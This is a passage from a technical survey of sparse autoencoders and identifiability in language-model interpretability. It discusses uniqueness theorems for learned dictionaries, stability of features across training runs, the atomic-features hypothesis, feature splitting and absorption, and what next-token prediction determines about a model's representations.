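The optimal dictionary is not always unique when the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features, although Cui and colleagues also state that it is, in the same limit. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives, which meet the condition. An SAE that instead used (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and their negatives could also reconstruct every point exactly. For example, it would represent (1, 0) as 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6). Both dictionaries therefore have zero reconstruction error, however sparse the features are. An ℓ1 penalty would favour the true one, because its code for (1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 1 instead of 1.4.

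*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves feature recovery for a modified training method called bias adaptation. Each learned feature has a bias, a constant that determines how easily the feature becomes active. Ordinary training adjusts the biases by gradient descent along with the other weights. Bias adaptation sets them separately, lowering the bias of any feature that is active more often than a target rate and raising it for features that are almost never active. The practical version gives different groups of features different target rates, from 10% of data points down to 0.1%, so the SAE can learn both common and rare features.

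According to the theorem, training quickly finds an atom nearly parallel to each true feature, even when there are more features than dimensions and several are active at once. This requires that any two features rarely occur together. Among the data points that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For 131,072 features, this limit is 0.28%, so features for dogs and leashes would violate it. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

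The proof also simplifies the training by holding the biases fixed at a suitable value, assuming that the true atoms are random, and making the SAE's output so small that the learned features do not affect one another. The SAE needs at least about d^1.5 atoms, which is 47 million for d = 131,072 features. The theorem guarantees one good atom for each true feature but does not cover the millions of others, so an analyst could not tell which atoms to trust. In simulations where the learned features could interact, far fewer atoms were enough.

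The researchers also tested the practical version on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. This version reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs, and its features were more consistent across three seeds. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. But these comparisons covered only the features with the strongest or most distinctive activations, about 200 or 33 out of 66,000.

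### When do two runs give the same codes?

All these experiments compare directions, but even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. Nelson and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem, described earlier, using a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. One encoder can use the first two atoms to represent the part of a data point that lies in the plane, while another uses the other two, and both give the same reconstruction. The example is artificial, since all the atoms lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active features. It shows that the problem is possible, but not that it occurs in trained SAEs.

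Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property to rule the problem out. They require it only for groups of atoms that arise in the data, because checking every possible group is impractical. If T is the set of features active in at least one of any two data points, and A_T contains the atoms for those features, then multiplying a vector by A_T must change its squared length by at most a fraction δ, for some δ below 1. Any two atoms in use appear together in some such group, so no two of them can be parallel.

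The features must also occur in varied combinations. For each feature, there must be two data points that share only that feature. This is a slightly stricter form of Garfinkle and Hillar's singleton intersection property. The code values on each observed support must also vary enough to fill a region of positive volume.

The original version of this last assumption was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the problem after the paper was accepted, when they used GPT-6 Astra to help translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They fixed the assumption, and the check also showed that two others were unnecessary.

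The resulting theorem compares two SAEs that meet these conditions, use q features per data point and reconstruct every data point to within a distance ε. After a signed permutation, matching atoms differ by at most

4√q (1 + 2/α) ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), where α² = 1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))².

The number ζ measures how varied the codes on a support are. The difference between the codes also goes to zero as ε does.

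The proof extends the earlier argument about intersecting planes to allow small errors. Because both SAEs reconstruct the data accurately, the subspace spanned by each support in the first SAE must nearly coincide with one in the second. Two supports that share only one feature then correspond to two supports in the second SAE that also share only one, and the two shared features are partners. The isometry condition keeps different subspaces far enough apart to make the match unambiguous.

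The theorem applies only if ε is very small. Nelson and colleagues used 40 active features and data of length 1, so ε could be at most about 0.007, even with perfect isometry and the most varied codes possible. On Pythia-160M, their most accurate SAE had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.38, more than 50 times too large. The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is also far smaller than the best possible one. With 4,096 atoms, this guaranteed value reduces the permitted error to less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰.

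### Training for stability

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE:

1. Codes can be negative, and the SAE keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. In an ordinary TopK SAE, representing both directions along a line takes two opposite atoms.
2. A penalty encourages the isometry condition by discouraging large inner products among the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to each input.
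3. The encoder refines the code in five steps instead of computing it in one.

iSAE is the SAE with the first two changes, and iSAE-ME is the one with all three. The table gives the results for different seeds on Pythia-160M. Support overlap is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Code difference is the distance between the codes relative to their average length.

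| SAE | Squared error | Support overlap | Code difference | Average cosine of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| Negative codes only | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

The TopK result shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes. The atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but a support overlap of 0.398 means that only about 23 of the 40 active features matched. Allowing negative codes raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty then reduced it to about 28, and adding the new encoder reduced it to about 22. The full version reconstructed the activations most accurately, but its supports and atoms were slightly less stable than those of the TopK SAE. No version improved both reconstruction and all three measures of stability. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty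 did help. There, iSAE had the highest support overlap, 0.585 compared with 0.519 for TopK, but a slightly larger error.

The penalty did bring the dictionary closer to an isometry. One measure of this is the sum of an atom's squared inner products with the other atoms in its group. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the average sum from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. But a low average does not establish the isometry condition that the theorem needs. If two of the 80 atoms were identical, the average would rise by only 0.025, but the condition would fail for every δ below 1.

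In simulations with random atoms, the full version was almost perfectly stable, with a support overlap of 0.997 compared with 0.113 for TopK. The simulations favoured the full version because the true codes could be negative, which TopK codes cannot be. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability on real activations comes mainly from optimisation. Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss.

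### Atoms inside the hull of the data

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every dictionary atom to be a weighted average of data points, so all the atoms lie inside the convex hull of the data. This is meant to avoid atoms that point in directions unrelated to any real activation. Reconstructions can still lie outside the hull, because the codes do not have to be proportions. This is the closest that SAE training comes to the polytope methods, but in the mixture problem the containment is reversed, with the data inside the hull of the atoms.

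The restriction can determine a basis when the codes are nonnegative, the fit is exact, the decoder adds no constant vector, and the atoms are linearly independent. Every data point then lies in the cone of nonnegative combinations of the atoms. The restriction places every atom in the corresponding cone of the data, so the two cones are the same. Because the atoms are linearly independent, they lie along the edges of this cone and are unique up to order and scale. But a weighted average of data points can lie on an edge only if the points themselves do. The data must therefore contain a pure example of every atom, which the scattering theorems do not require. In an overcomplete dictionary, surplus atoms can lie anywhere inside the cone, so the argument does not determine them.

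In experiments on four vision models, small changes to the training data could substantially change the dictionary an ordinary SAE learned. Traditional dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less accurately. Nelson and colleagues report that keeping atoms inside the hull improved stability, measured by the cosines between atoms. Song and colleagues warn that this restriction may limit what the dictionary can represent.

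None of the SAE training methods described here uses a determinant or volume term. The nearest equivalent is the isometry penalty of Nelson and colleagues. For a small group T of atoms of length 1, the penalty is zero exactly when the atoms are perpendicular, which is also when det(A_TᵀA_T) reaches its maximum of 1. The penalty therefore pushes small groups of atoms to span a large volume. Hu and Huang's criterion instead limits the size of the codes and selects the dictionary with the smallest volume, so their theorem does not apply to the penalty. If the true atoms are not perpendicular, the penalty can be lower for the wrong atoms than for the true ones.

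## Is there evidence for one set of atomic features in language models?

Many features differ between separate training runs, but many others recur, especially common ones. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offered an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a language model builds its representations from one fixed set of features, which they call atomic, and that each SAE finds only the features that are most common in its training data. They prove that such a set would be unique and test other consequences of their hypothesis.

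### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The postulate is that a model represents every input as As, where the d atoms have length 1 and the code s is nonnegative with at most q nonzero entries. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2q nonzero entries,

for some fixed γ > 0. Any 2q atoms are then linearly independent, so each data point has only one sparse code.

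The theorem also requires that, for every set of q features, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the codes that use only those features. When q is at least 2, this takes infinitely many inputs for every set. Real text cannot meet this condition because, as with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, there are far too many sets to cover, and some cannot occur, such as those that include "cat" but not "animal".

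Now suppose that a rival dictionary with d′ atoms and at most q′ active features also fits every input exactly and satisfies the isometry condition. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- q′ cannot be less than q.
- If d′ = d and q′ = q, the rival is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If d′ is less than d, then q′ is at least 2q.

Earlier sparse uniqueness theorems fixed both numbers in advance. Rivals with more atoms and at least q active features remain possible.

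The factor of two is the best possible when q = 1. Suppose the atoms point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one feature is active at a time. A rival set with only the first two atoms reproduces all the data, but it must use both atoms for points along (1, 1).

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of the nine combinations needed only one active feature per object, while the dictionary of six colours and shapes needed two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the codes in the example are not rich. No object has two colours, and each colour or shape is either fully present or absent. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane, so a single atom, which covers only a line, could not represent them all.

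### The matching argument

To prove the third result, suppose that q′ is at most 2q − 1. We need to show that the rival has at least d atoms. Because the codes are rich, the subspace spanned by any q atoms lies inside one spanned by q′ rival atoms. Each atom is therefore a unique combination of at most q′ rival atoms, and we link it to the rival atoms in that combination. It is enough to pair each atom with a different rival atom linked to it.

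By Hall's marriage theorem, such a pairing exists if every group of atoms has links to at least as many rival atoms as the group has members. The assumptions only give information about small groups:

1. A group of up to 2q atoms has links to at least as many rival atoms, because the atoms in the group are linearly independent.
2. A group of up to q atoms has links to at most 2q − 1 rival atoms, because the whole group lies in the span of q′ of them.

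Suppose some larger group violates Hall's condition. The smallest such group has at least 2q + 1 atoms. Peng and colleagues show how to join these atoms into a tree in which each branch connects two atoms linked to the same rival atom, with a different rival atom for each branch. A connected piece of this tree with 2q branches has 2q + 1 atoms, which we can divide into two sides so that every branch runs from one side to the other. The smaller side has at most q atoms but has links to 2q rival atoms, which contradicts the second fact. Hall's condition therefore holds for every group.

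### What small dictionaries should find

An SAE never fits exactly, and it may have far fewer atoms than the model has features. Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for this case. Consider a dictionary of w atoms with at most q active features, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the w most common. The dictionary then contains a close match for atom i whenever

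pᵢ ≥ C T,

where C does not depend on w or d. This theorem does not need every combination of features to occur. It requires that each feature is sometimes active without any given other feature, and that the strengths of the active features vary smoothly.

For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair to save space. But describing a tree alone would then take two words, one of them meaning "without the pavement". The proof makes this precise with subspaces. If the dictionary accurately reconstructs the data on one support, some set of learned atoms must span nearly the same subspace as that data. Intersecting these subspaces isolates the individual atoms, as with the intersecting planes described earlier.

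The guarantee is very weak. With 32 active features, the proof gives a value of C above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the features left out would need a total probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee few atoms. If the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of w, which is 64 for an SAE with 4,096 atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms in simulations and think that the bound can be improved. For real SAEs, the theorem motivates the following predictions but does not prove them:

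- Many features in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough SAE contains both broad features and the narrower features that fall under them.

### Persistence across sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. They collected about 90 million vectors from each model and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. They kept 32 features active in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest.

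An atom counts as persistent if it has a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, with no two atoms sharing a match. For SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of atoms were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The shares were lower at the other two sizes in the table. The last two columns show the results after Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller SAE with 128 active features and left the larger ones unchanged.

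| Atoms in the smaller SAE | Gemini, original | Nemotron, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The recovery principle assumes that an SAE of any size uses the true number of active features, q, which nobody knows. Retraining the SAEs with 4,096 and 32,768 atoms brought their numbers of active features closer to those of the larger SAEs, which fits this assumption better. Three of those four shares fell. In simulations where the SAEs used the known value of q, more than 90% of features persisted on average when the researchers compared activations instead of directions. For real SAEs with 4,096 atoms, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%, even with a more lenient threshold. The gap could mean that the real SAEs used the wrong number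 of active features or that the postulate is only partly true.

Common features persisted more often, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But common features also appear in more training examples, so they might be easier to learn consistently even without a fixed set of atoms.

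A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost never that close, so the matches are not accidental. But a blend of two atoms can also pass the threshold. If the atoms for "pet" and "cat" are perpendicular, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it could match "pet" in one larger SAE and "cat" in another and count as persistent.

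Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule that discards any atom with more than one possible match. It would exclude this blend, but an uneven blend with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 would still pass. Comparing activations doesn't reliably exclude blends either, because a blend of "pet" and "cat" that is active only on texts about cats could match the "cat" feature.

### Persistence across data

For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of the atoms had matches. Under the stricter rule, the range was 25% to 57%. Principal components matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%.

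The comparison shows that similar data alone do not make every method find the same directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because small changes in the data can rotate them freely when their variances are similar. Some of the collections also overlapped, and the largest contained all the others.

The theory describes one model at a time, but Peng and colleagues speculate that different models might share the same features and represent them in different directions. They compared activations between the two models' largest SAEs and found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to about 27,000. These included features for trade tariffs, with a correlation of 0.65, and for trigonometric half-angle identities, with a correlation of 0.58.

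### Parents, children and feature splitting

Researchers have often found that broad features disappear as SAEs grow. For example, Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. This is called feature splitting, and it seems to contradict the third prediction.

Peng and colleagues use a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", to explain how a broad feature can disappear and then return as an SAE grows. An SAE with room for one feature learns a blend dominated by "pet", which is active for both animals. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately, including "pet".

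They tested this on words grouped by their first letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological classification. For each category, they chose the SAE feature that identified it best and scored that feature on new examples. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms had the highest average scores at every level. The SAEs detected continents reliably only when the researchers embedded a question such as "what continent is Paris in" rather than just the city's name.

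An average that rises with dictionary size is weak evidence, because a larger dictionary has more candidate features for every category. A broad feature that disappears and then returns is more informative. The table shows how often the feature chosen for the letter "a" was active on words with each of four beginnings.

| Atoms in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
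| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the largest SAE used 128 active features, while the other two used 32. When Peng and colleagues also allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active features, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, the original experiment does not show that size alone brings the broad feature back.

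### Directions that are not unique

Parent and child features violate the richness condition, because the parent is active whenever the child is, like "dog" and "leash" in the earlier example. The identity from that example is a special case, with λ = −1, of

s_p a_p + s_c a_c = (s_p + λs_c) a_p + s_c (a_c − λa_p).

Here p is the parent and c the child. If λ ≥ 0, the new parent value is positive exactly when the old one was, and the child value stays the same. So every feature is active on the same inputs as before, but the child's direction is no longer unique.

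For example, let a_p = (1, 0) and a_c = (0, 1), and take a data point with s_p = 1 and s_c = 2. With λ = 0.5, the child atom becomes (−0.5, 1) and the parent value becomes 2. The data point is still (1, 2), since 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 1) = (1, 2).

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a version of the recovery principle for families of one parent and two children that guarantees only the activation patterns. When the atoms are perpendicular, the cosine between the old and new child atoms is 1/√(1 + λ²), which falls below 0.7 once λ exceeds about 1.02. A child feature could therefore be active on exactly the same inputs in two SAEs and still fail the direction test.

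### Feature absorption

A negative λ causes a different problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies a parent and child feature that both have the value 1 when active. Setting λ = −δ, for δ between 0 and 1, adds part of the parent atom to the child atom and lowers the parent's value to 1 − δ whenever the child is active. At δ = 1, the parent feature is inactive on those inputs, and the child feature has absorbed it.

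The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but absorption lowers the ℓ1 penalty. If both features are active on 5% of inputs and the parent alone on 20%, the average ℓ1 norm is 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20, which falls from 0.30 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.25 with full absorption (δ = 1). In a simulation with these frequencies and perpendicular atoms, the SAE learned a parent feature that was inactive whenever the child was active.

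Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in real SAEs. In one trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words that start with S did not activate on the word "short", but a separate feature for "short" did. The "short" feature's direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and removing that component eliminated the feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found some absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones. It was more frequent in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features.

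Peng and colleagues reply that a child feature can be stronger than its parent. If s_p = 0.4 and s_c = 0.9, full absorption would give the parent a value of −0.5, which a nonnegative code does not allow. Their theorem assumes that such cases occur. It also measures only reconstruction error and allows q active features on every input, so a sparser code has no advantage. Absorption does help an SAE with too few active features, because turning off the parent leaves room for another feature. The reply therefore depends on choosing the number of active features correctly, and it doesn't explain why absorption increased with SAE size in Gemma, unless those SAEs were still too small or too sparse.

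### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs do not find a complete set of indivisible features at any size. To test completeness, they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, so the smaller SAE had missed information. For example, a 1,536-atom SAE trained on GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest atoms in a 768-atom SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The recovery principle predicts this, because larger SAEs should add rarer atoms.

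Their second test is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained a "meta-SAE" to reconstruct the 49,152 atoms of one SAE from a smaller dictionary of 2,304, using about four for each. The parts of the Albert Einstein atom included science, fame and Germany. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms.

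Peng and colleagues reply that such atoms are "molecules", blends that an SAE learns when it has too few atoms or too few active features. The directions for words beginning with "a" had a median cosine with one another of 0.14 in their SAE with 32,768 atoms and 0.01 in the one with 131,072, as if the shared "a" component had separated out. The second SAE also had twice as many active features, so either change could be responsible. They also treat the atoms of the largest SAE as the true ones when they break down molecules, but a still larger SAE might split those atoms again.

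The two sides tested different representations. Leask et al. and Chanin et al. studied activations inside models that predict the next word, while Peng et al. studied embeddings of whole texts. Leask et al. also did not test very large SAEs. Peng et al. name the activations inside language models as a natural next test. Until someone runs it, the persistence results apply directly only to embedding models.

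### Circles and other multidimensional features

Circular arrangements, like that of the months mentioned earlier, raise a different objection, which is that some features may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define multidimensional features that do not reduce to separate one-dimensional ones. They found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months, for example to find the day two days after Monday. They report that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time.

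Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) challenge the claim of continuity in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed. The model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. Moving the activation in a late layer had a smoother effect, which they attribute to late layers representing the output instead of the weekday.

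They also looked for anything between the days on the ring. Mentioning a time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it off the ring in the direction associated with later times changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, activations clustered around the seven days, and the spaces between them were empty.

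Seven separate features fit these results better than one continuous feature. But under the atomic postulate, the seven atoms can't all lie in the plane of the circle, because any three of them would then be linearly dependent. So they would also have to differ outside that plane.

Peng and colleagues reply that circles can come from feature values alone, without the features' directions. They embedded the names of all 366 days of the year and selected 12 features related to months. Plotting the values of those features produced a curved arrangement like that of the raw embeddings. Eight colour features similarly reproduced the arrangement of 374 colours. They chose these features by inspection, so the examples show that one-dimensional features can produce such shapes, not that they always do. They also don't explain how a model that uses a circle for arithmetic would do the same calculation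 with separate features.

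## Is a unique basis the true one?

The volume theorems, the comparisons of SAE runs and the theory of atomic features all concern whether different analysts would arrive at the same basis. Analysts could agree on a basis that has little to do with how the data arose or how the network works. Four claims about a basis each need different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
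| Unique | The criterion has one optimum, up to order and scale | A proof, and data that meet its assumptions |
| Repeatable | Separate training runs reach the same basis | Several training runs |
| True | The atoms match the variables that generated the data | Knowledge of those variables |
| Used | Later layers of the network compute with these directions | Interventions on activations, or an analysis of the weights |

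A proof that a basis is unique does not show that training will find it reliably, that it matches the variables that generated the data, or that the network computes with it. Training can stop at a different local optimum each time, even when the global optimum is unique. Getting the same basis every time is weak evidence that it matches the variables behind the data, since a program that ignored the data and always returned the coordinate axes would also be repeatable. The network may also compute with different variables from the ones that generated the data.

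Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal model produces it, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches an unobserved ground truth, which requires assumptions about the world. They prove that ICA on an autoencoder's codes approximately recovers the true variables if those variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

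They tested this on images whose true generating variables were known, using a score called modularity, which is high when each learned variable follows only one true variable. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, a plain autoencoder scored 0.34 without ICA and 0.79 with it. On real images of a robotics setup, the scores were 0.42 and 0.44. They also used the true variables to choose the training settings, which an analyst of a language model could not do.

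### One square, two unique answers

In the earlier example, the data lay at the four corners of a square. The volume criterion gave the axes if the analyst assumed a square and the diagonals if the analyst assumed a diamond. Now suppose the data are spread evenly over the whole square with corners (±1, ±1).

Tatli and Erdogan's theorems still give the same two answers, each of them unique. With the axes, the codes are the data points themselves. With the diagonals, whose atoms are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the codes are

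s₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2.

These codes fill the diamond because |s₁| + |s₂| equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The table shows the smallest area that each pair of atoms can span while keeping the codes inside the assumed polytope.

| Basis | Area if codes must lie in the square | Area if codes must lie in the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | 1 | 4 |
| Diagonals | 2 | 2 |

The volume criterion picks the smaller area in each column. Comparing areas between columns is meaningless, because the size of each polytope is a convention. If the absolute values in the diamond could sum to 2, the area for the diagonals would fall from 2 to 1/2.

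Two different pairs of features can produce the same evenly filled square. The features can lie along the axes, with independent values spread evenly between −1 and 1, or along the diagonals, with values a and b spread evenly over the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1. Both bases reconstruct every point exactly, so neither reconstruction error nor more data can distinguish them. ICA would return the axes, because only those features are independent. That would be a mistake if the true features were the diagonals, where one feature must be zero when the other is at its maximum.

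Squires and Ravikumar make such choices an explicit part of the model by specifying the set of distributions that the concepts may have. They show that the same problem arises with random noise. Suppose an observation is u half the time and v half the time. Two equally common concepts could each produce their own value. Alternatively, one concept could be present three-quarters of the time, producing u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept, present the remaining quarter of the time, always produces v. Both explanations fit perfectly, but observing v identifies the concept under the first and leaves the two concepts equally likely under the second.

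The square and the diamond are exactly tied only in two dimensions, where rotating one by 45 degrees gives the other. In three dimensions, the diamond becomes an octahedron, which has six corners, while a cube has eight. No linear map turns one into the other, so data that fill a cube cannot fill an octahedron, and the shape of the data would be evidence against the octahedron. With lopsided polytopes, the ambiguity described earlier occurs in any number of dimensions.

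### What next-token prediction determines

Another group of theorems starts from how language models are trained. For a text t, let x(t) be the model's activations in its last layer, and let g_y be the vector that its final weights assign to the token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(g_y·x(t)). Comparing y with a reference token y₀ removes the constant of proportionality:

log p(y|t) − log p(y₀|t) = (g_y − g_y₀)·x(t).

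Suppose that another model, with activations x′(t), makes exactly the same predictions. Choose m tokens whose difference vectors g_y − g_y₀ are linearly independent in the original model, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix G. Let G′ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. Then Gᵀx(t) = G′ᵀx′(t), so

x(t) = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ x′(t).

The same matrix converts one model's activations into the other's for every text. It is invertible if the activations x(t) span all m dimensions. The requirements on the tokens and on the activations together make up the diversity condition.

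The result requires identical predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are close but whose activations differ by a nonlinear transformation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) measures closeness by the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and obtains an approximate version of the result. Both papers analyse only the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers by assuming that the rest of the network roughly preserves small distances, but they acknowledge that this assumption is hard to test.

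These theorems compare models with each other. To connect activations with human concepts, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete latent concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. If the model predicts perfectly and the text almost determines the concepts, then

x(t) ≈ A ℓ(t) + b,

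where ℓ(t) lists the logarithm of the probability of every combination of concept values, given the text.

The theorem requires as many dimensions as there are combinations of concept values. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, so a layer of 4,096 dimensions would cover only twelve such concepts. The diversity condition also contains a mistake, because it requires an invertible matrix whose columns are differences between two lists of probabilities. Each list sums to 1, so every column sums to 0 and the matrix can't be invertible. The mistake has limited effect because the formula for x(t) doesn't use the matrix's inverse. At a minimum, the activations lose a constant added to all the log-probabilities, which the analyst can restore because the probabilities must sum to 1.

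Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace the combinations with a separate log-probability for each concept, so there can be more concepts than dimensions. This version also needs the assumption that, as the text comes closer to determining the concepts, their probabilities become almost the same whichever next token they are conditioned on. They defend this by arguing that a single token usually relates to few concepts. But "chien" as the next token nearly proves that a text is in French, and "dog" that it is in English, so the two sets of probabilities hardly overlap. In the limit, the assumption would make the next token independent of the concepts, so the text would not help predict it.

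### What a linear map leaves open

Even if all these assumptions held, the theorems would establish only the model that the earlier sections assumed. Apart from the constant b, x(t) = Aℓ(t) is X = AS with log-probabilities as codes. An analyst can still insert any invertible matrix W and its inverse between A and ℓ(t), and next-token prediction gives no reason to prefer one choice of W. Liu, Gao and colleagues therefore call the recovery of individual concepts ill-posed and add a sparsity assumption to select a solution.

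Sparsity here applies to the probabilities rather than to the codes, because log-probabilities reverse the usual convention. A concept with probability 0.99 has a code value of about −0.01, and one with probability 0.01 has a value of about −4.6. Absent concepts therefore have the entries largest in magnitude, so the theorems about zeros do not apply directly to these codes.

The remaining ambiguity matters for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if learned concepts match the true ones only up to a linear map, each learned direction may change every concept at once. Moving along the rotated atom (0.6, 0.8) from the first example would change both original features.

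Nelson, Fumero and colleagues measured how much ICA reduces the mismatch between activations in two independently trained versions of Pythia-160M. As a share of the width of the activation space, the average mismatch was 0.219 after reordering coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. Computing the best rotation requires both models. ICA, which runs on each model separately, reduced the mismatch to 0.202, about a quarter of the way from reordering to the best rotation.

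### Labels, pairs and dependencies

Extra information about the data can remove the ambiguity. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use class labels. In their example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the classes separates "shell" from all three shark concepts, and separates "predator" and "sleek body" from both turtle concepts. Separating "predator" from "sleek body" would take another class, such as a harmless fish with a sleek body.

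The theorem allows any smooth map from concepts to pictures that sends different sets of concept values to different pictures. But it assumes that the concepts are independent within each class and that the learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, so it treats class membership, such as being a shark, as a matter of degree.

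Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts instead of labels. The difference between the activations for two paired texts depends only on the concepts that changed, so the method looks for a sparse description of these differences. It can recover the concepts up to order and scale if they change in sufficiently varied combinations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that the method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. This is the same problem as with "dog" and "leash".

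An earlier paper, *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), shows how to identify only chosen concepts, so the other latent variables can remain unknown. The researchers start from a general dataset and filter it by concept, for example by keeping only images of dark red objects. They prove that n + 2 datasets can be enough to identify n concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift. They do not claim that their latent variables are the ones that produced the data.

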